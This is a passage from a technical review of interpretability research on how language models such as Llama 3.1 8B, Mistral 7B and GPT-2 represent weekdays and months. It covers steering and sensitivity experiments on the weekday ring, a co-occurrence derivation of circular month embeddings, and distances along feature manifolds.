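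The model can also produce a wide output without steering. When the list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's output broadened, then narrowed again only after about 300 more numbers. Steering along a straight line may therefore pass close to states that the model reaches on its own, but that represent uncertainty about the distribution.

### Sensitivity around the weekday ring

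*Spokes, not a Ring* challenges the view that the weekday circle is continuous. Its main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, and it repeats the sensitivity measurements in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. The researchers placed each weekday in 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They avoided arithmetic questions because those lead the model to name a day, which could make the response discrete. Weekday names had 74% of the next-token probability after the arithmetic questions and 2% at the end of the sentences.

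They fitted a spline through the seven weekday centroids at layer 2, moved the weekday token's activation around it in equal steps, and recorded the effect at the final full stop, reading the activation at layer 28 for Llama and Mistral. The output and the later activation barely changed near each centroid but changed quickly between centroids, so a plot of the response looks like a staircase. The difference between the flat and steep parts grew from layer to layer.

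They also computed the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each coordinate of the later activation changes in response to a small change in each coordinate of the steered activation. Its Frobenius norm summarises the sensitivity in all directions. Across a grid covering the ring, its interior and its surroundings, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, which extended outwards from the ring like spokes. The table gives the ratio of sensitivity between the days to sensitivity at the days, measured on the ring.

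| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the space of the centroids | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Earlier work had found that ordinary activations can lie on plateaus where small changes have little effect. By that standard, the seven weekdays look like ordinary activations, but the arcs between them do not. The researchers acknowledge that low sensitivity may not identify ordinary activations reliably. The ratios are large only for movement along the ring, which turns one day into another. In other directions, the contrast is modest in Llama and Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL.

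To test whether the pattern only reflects the scores of the seven weekday names in the output, the researchers removed 14 weekday tokens from the output and measured again. The response shrank, but its seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold rhythm most closely were unrelated to weekdays.

### Time of day

If the ring encoded the time of the week, each day would cover about 51°, and the earliest and latest hours would lie about 26° on either side of the day's centre. *Spokes, not a Ring* tests this with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", using 22 clock hours and all seven days. Early hours moved the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. However, the largest average shift was 6.3°, about a quarter of the expected 26°. Weather and mood phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty"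 caused shifts of similar size.

The model represented the hour mainly along the first principal component, while the second and third contained the weekday ring. Of the variation among the average activations for each hour, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the ring.

The researchers tested whether the small shift inside the plane affects what the model predicts about time. They used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and computed an average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 written forms of clock times. Moving the weekday activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute), although this movement should correspond to 12 hours if the ring is continuous. They also moved the activation by the same distance along the difference between "late" and "early" phrases, after removing the part along the ring.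 The predicted time became 1.8 hours earlier when they moved towards "early" and 1.1 hours later when they moved towards "late".

This is the best evidence against a continuous time of the week, because it shows where the model represents the hour and that the ring has almost no effect on it. However, the results are for Llama 3.1 8B, while Engels and colleagues used Mistral 7B. Repeating the steering experiment in Mistral would test their claim more directly.

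### Uncertainty and ordinary text

A point between two days could also mean that the model is unsure which day is right. To test this, the researchers wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," varying the pair of days and how strongly the sentence favoured one of them. They read the activation at the full stop in layer 28. As the sentence became more balanced, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed near one day's spoke. For pairs two days apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angular distance from the nearest spoke hardly changed, going from 0.19 to 0.22 days.

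Averaging positions on the ring could cause errors in a model's later layers. The average of Monday and Wednesday points towards Tuesday, at 0.62 of the radius, so those layers could treat uncertainty between the two days as a definite Tuesday. Five other sets of prompts gave the same pattern for days two or three apart, but the spokes of adjacent days were too close for the two groups to separate cleanly. The experiment is therefore less informative about the arcs between adjacent days, which are the ones in dispute.

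In the final experiment, the researchers looked for anything else that might fill these arcs. They collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in the name of a day, from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They fitted the plane of the ring to activations from about a third of the excerpts and projected the rest onto it. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, typically 0.65 radii from their centroid, while adjacent days were 0.90 radii apart. The researchers then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters. The context had mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating them around the ring.

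This explains most of the scatter, but the model receives the original activation, without the average subtracted. In the plane itself, activations from ordinary text do fall between the days. It remains an open question whether later layers discount the shared shift. The choice of excerpts also favours seven clusters, because the final token always names one of the seven days. Intermediate values would be more likely to appear in a search that included "weekend", "midnight" or phrases such as "the day after tomorrow".

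### Smooth outputs from points the model never visits

*Spokes, not a Ring* also repeats its measurements on the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 again changed the output in steps, while steering the answer position at layer 28 changed it smoothly. Both sides' measurements can therefore be right. The two sides disagree about whether a smooth change in the output shows that the model represents values between the days.

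A simple readout shows why it does not. Suppose the model gives day d the score β cos(θ − θ_d), where θ is the steered angle, θ_d is the day's own angle and β sets how strongly the score depends on the angle. This needs only seven fixed directions. If m is the midpoint between Wednesday and Thursday, the log odds of Thursday over Wednesday are

2β sin(π/7) sin(θ − m)

This changes smoothly with θ even if no text produces an activation between the two days. With β = 10, Thursday's share of the probability (counting only these two days) rises from 10% to 90% over 29° of the 51° between them. With β = 50, the same rise takes only 6° and looks like a step. Later layers could amplify differences in this way, which would explain why steering far from the output gives sharper steps.

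The same calculation also weakens the case for discrete states. A model that stored a continuous time of the week would still have to round it to a day whenever the day's name mattered, so its response to steering would also have steps. The direct tests of time, uncertainty and ordinary text are therefore more informative than the shape of that response.

The two sides also examine different positions in the prompt. The text already specifies the day at the weekday token, but at the answer position the model may divide its probability between neighbouring days, so points between centroids could represent real uncertainty there. Recording where the model's activations fall on questions that are hard for it would test this without steering.

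### A circle from word counts

Neither side disputes that the days form a circle, and the statistics of language offer an explanation that does not require intermediate values. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives the circle in word-embedding models, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. With enough dimensions, and a further condition on M that keeps the mathematics simple, training produces vectors whose dot products are

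wᵢ·wⱼ = Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Suppose that for two months, this value depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, so that Mᵢⱼ = C(i − j). The function C is the same in both directions and repeats after 12 months. Multiplying M by a wave with k cycles per year then gives the same wave back, scaled by a number λₖ:

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), with λₖ = Σₘ C(m) cos(2πkm/12)

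To check this, replace j with i − m and expand the cosine. The sine terms cancel because C(m) = C(−m). A sine wave with the same k has the same λₖ. The waves are therefore the eigenvectors of M, and PCA returns them as principal components, in pairs of one cosine and one sine. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the calendar, which makes λₖ largest for the slowest wave, k = 1. The first two coordinates of month i are then proportional to

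(cos 2πi/12, sin 2πi/12)

These points form a circle in calendar order. The faster waves add smaller ripples that bend the circle out of its plane. The derivation uses only the 12 months and does not cover points between them.

The researchers found that the prediction for months closely matched both word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and activations from Gemma 2 2B. They did not test weekdays, but the same derivation applies with 7 in place of 12 if weekday co-occurrence has the same symmetry. Exceptions also fit the theory. "May" is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, and the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail.

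When the researchers removed the co-occurrence of every pair of months from the statistics, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the correct order. The order can be recovered from how often each month occurs with seasonal words, such as "ski", which occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach", which occurs more often with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words were not.

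In the accompanying theory, every seasonal word is tied to its own time of year, which can fall anywhere in the calendar. Months, unlike weekdays, may therefore have many words that belong between them. The "winter" tokens that Engels and colleagues saw between December and January fit this idea, although word statistics alone don't show that a language model treats such positions as times of year.

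### Distances along a curve

Modell and colleagues ask what distance along a feature manifold means. They add the assumption that for nearby values z and z′ at distance D, the cosine similarity of their directions is a smooth, decreasing function g(D²). For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2g(D²). Since g(0) = 1, this is approximately −2g′(0)D² when D is small. Each short step in the concept therefore has a proportional length in activation space, and adding up the steps gives

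length of the path in activation space = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the path in the concept

Modell and colleagues tested this on years of the 20th century in GPT-2. The years lay along a curve in nearly perfect calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances between them were not proportional to the number of years. The researchers then measured the gaps between years on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and these gaps had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after finding that plain years did not fit, so the result needs confirmation on other models. For dates in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, an ordinary yearly circle gave a correlation of 0.97.

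The theorem is of little use for seven separate weekdays. No continuous path connects isolated values, so the length of a spline between them has no meaning under the theory. The theorem would apply to the time of the week, which is continuous, but the time-of-day results for Llama suggest that the weekday ring does not represent it.

### The ring as a computational device

Word embeddings form a circle of months, although they have no layers and perform no arithmetic. A ring in a language model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses an algorithm that rotates it. GPT-2's failure at calendar arithmetic and Llama 3.1 8B's use of base-10 addition are both consistent with this.

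However, evidence for seven discrete states does not rule out such an algorithm. Adding the angles of two whole days with the "clock" method always gives one of the same seven angles, so the network never has to represent a point between them. The character counts that Claude 3.5 Haiku compares by rotation are also whole numbers. Showing that a model computes with a ring therefore does not show that the positions between the known values mean anything.
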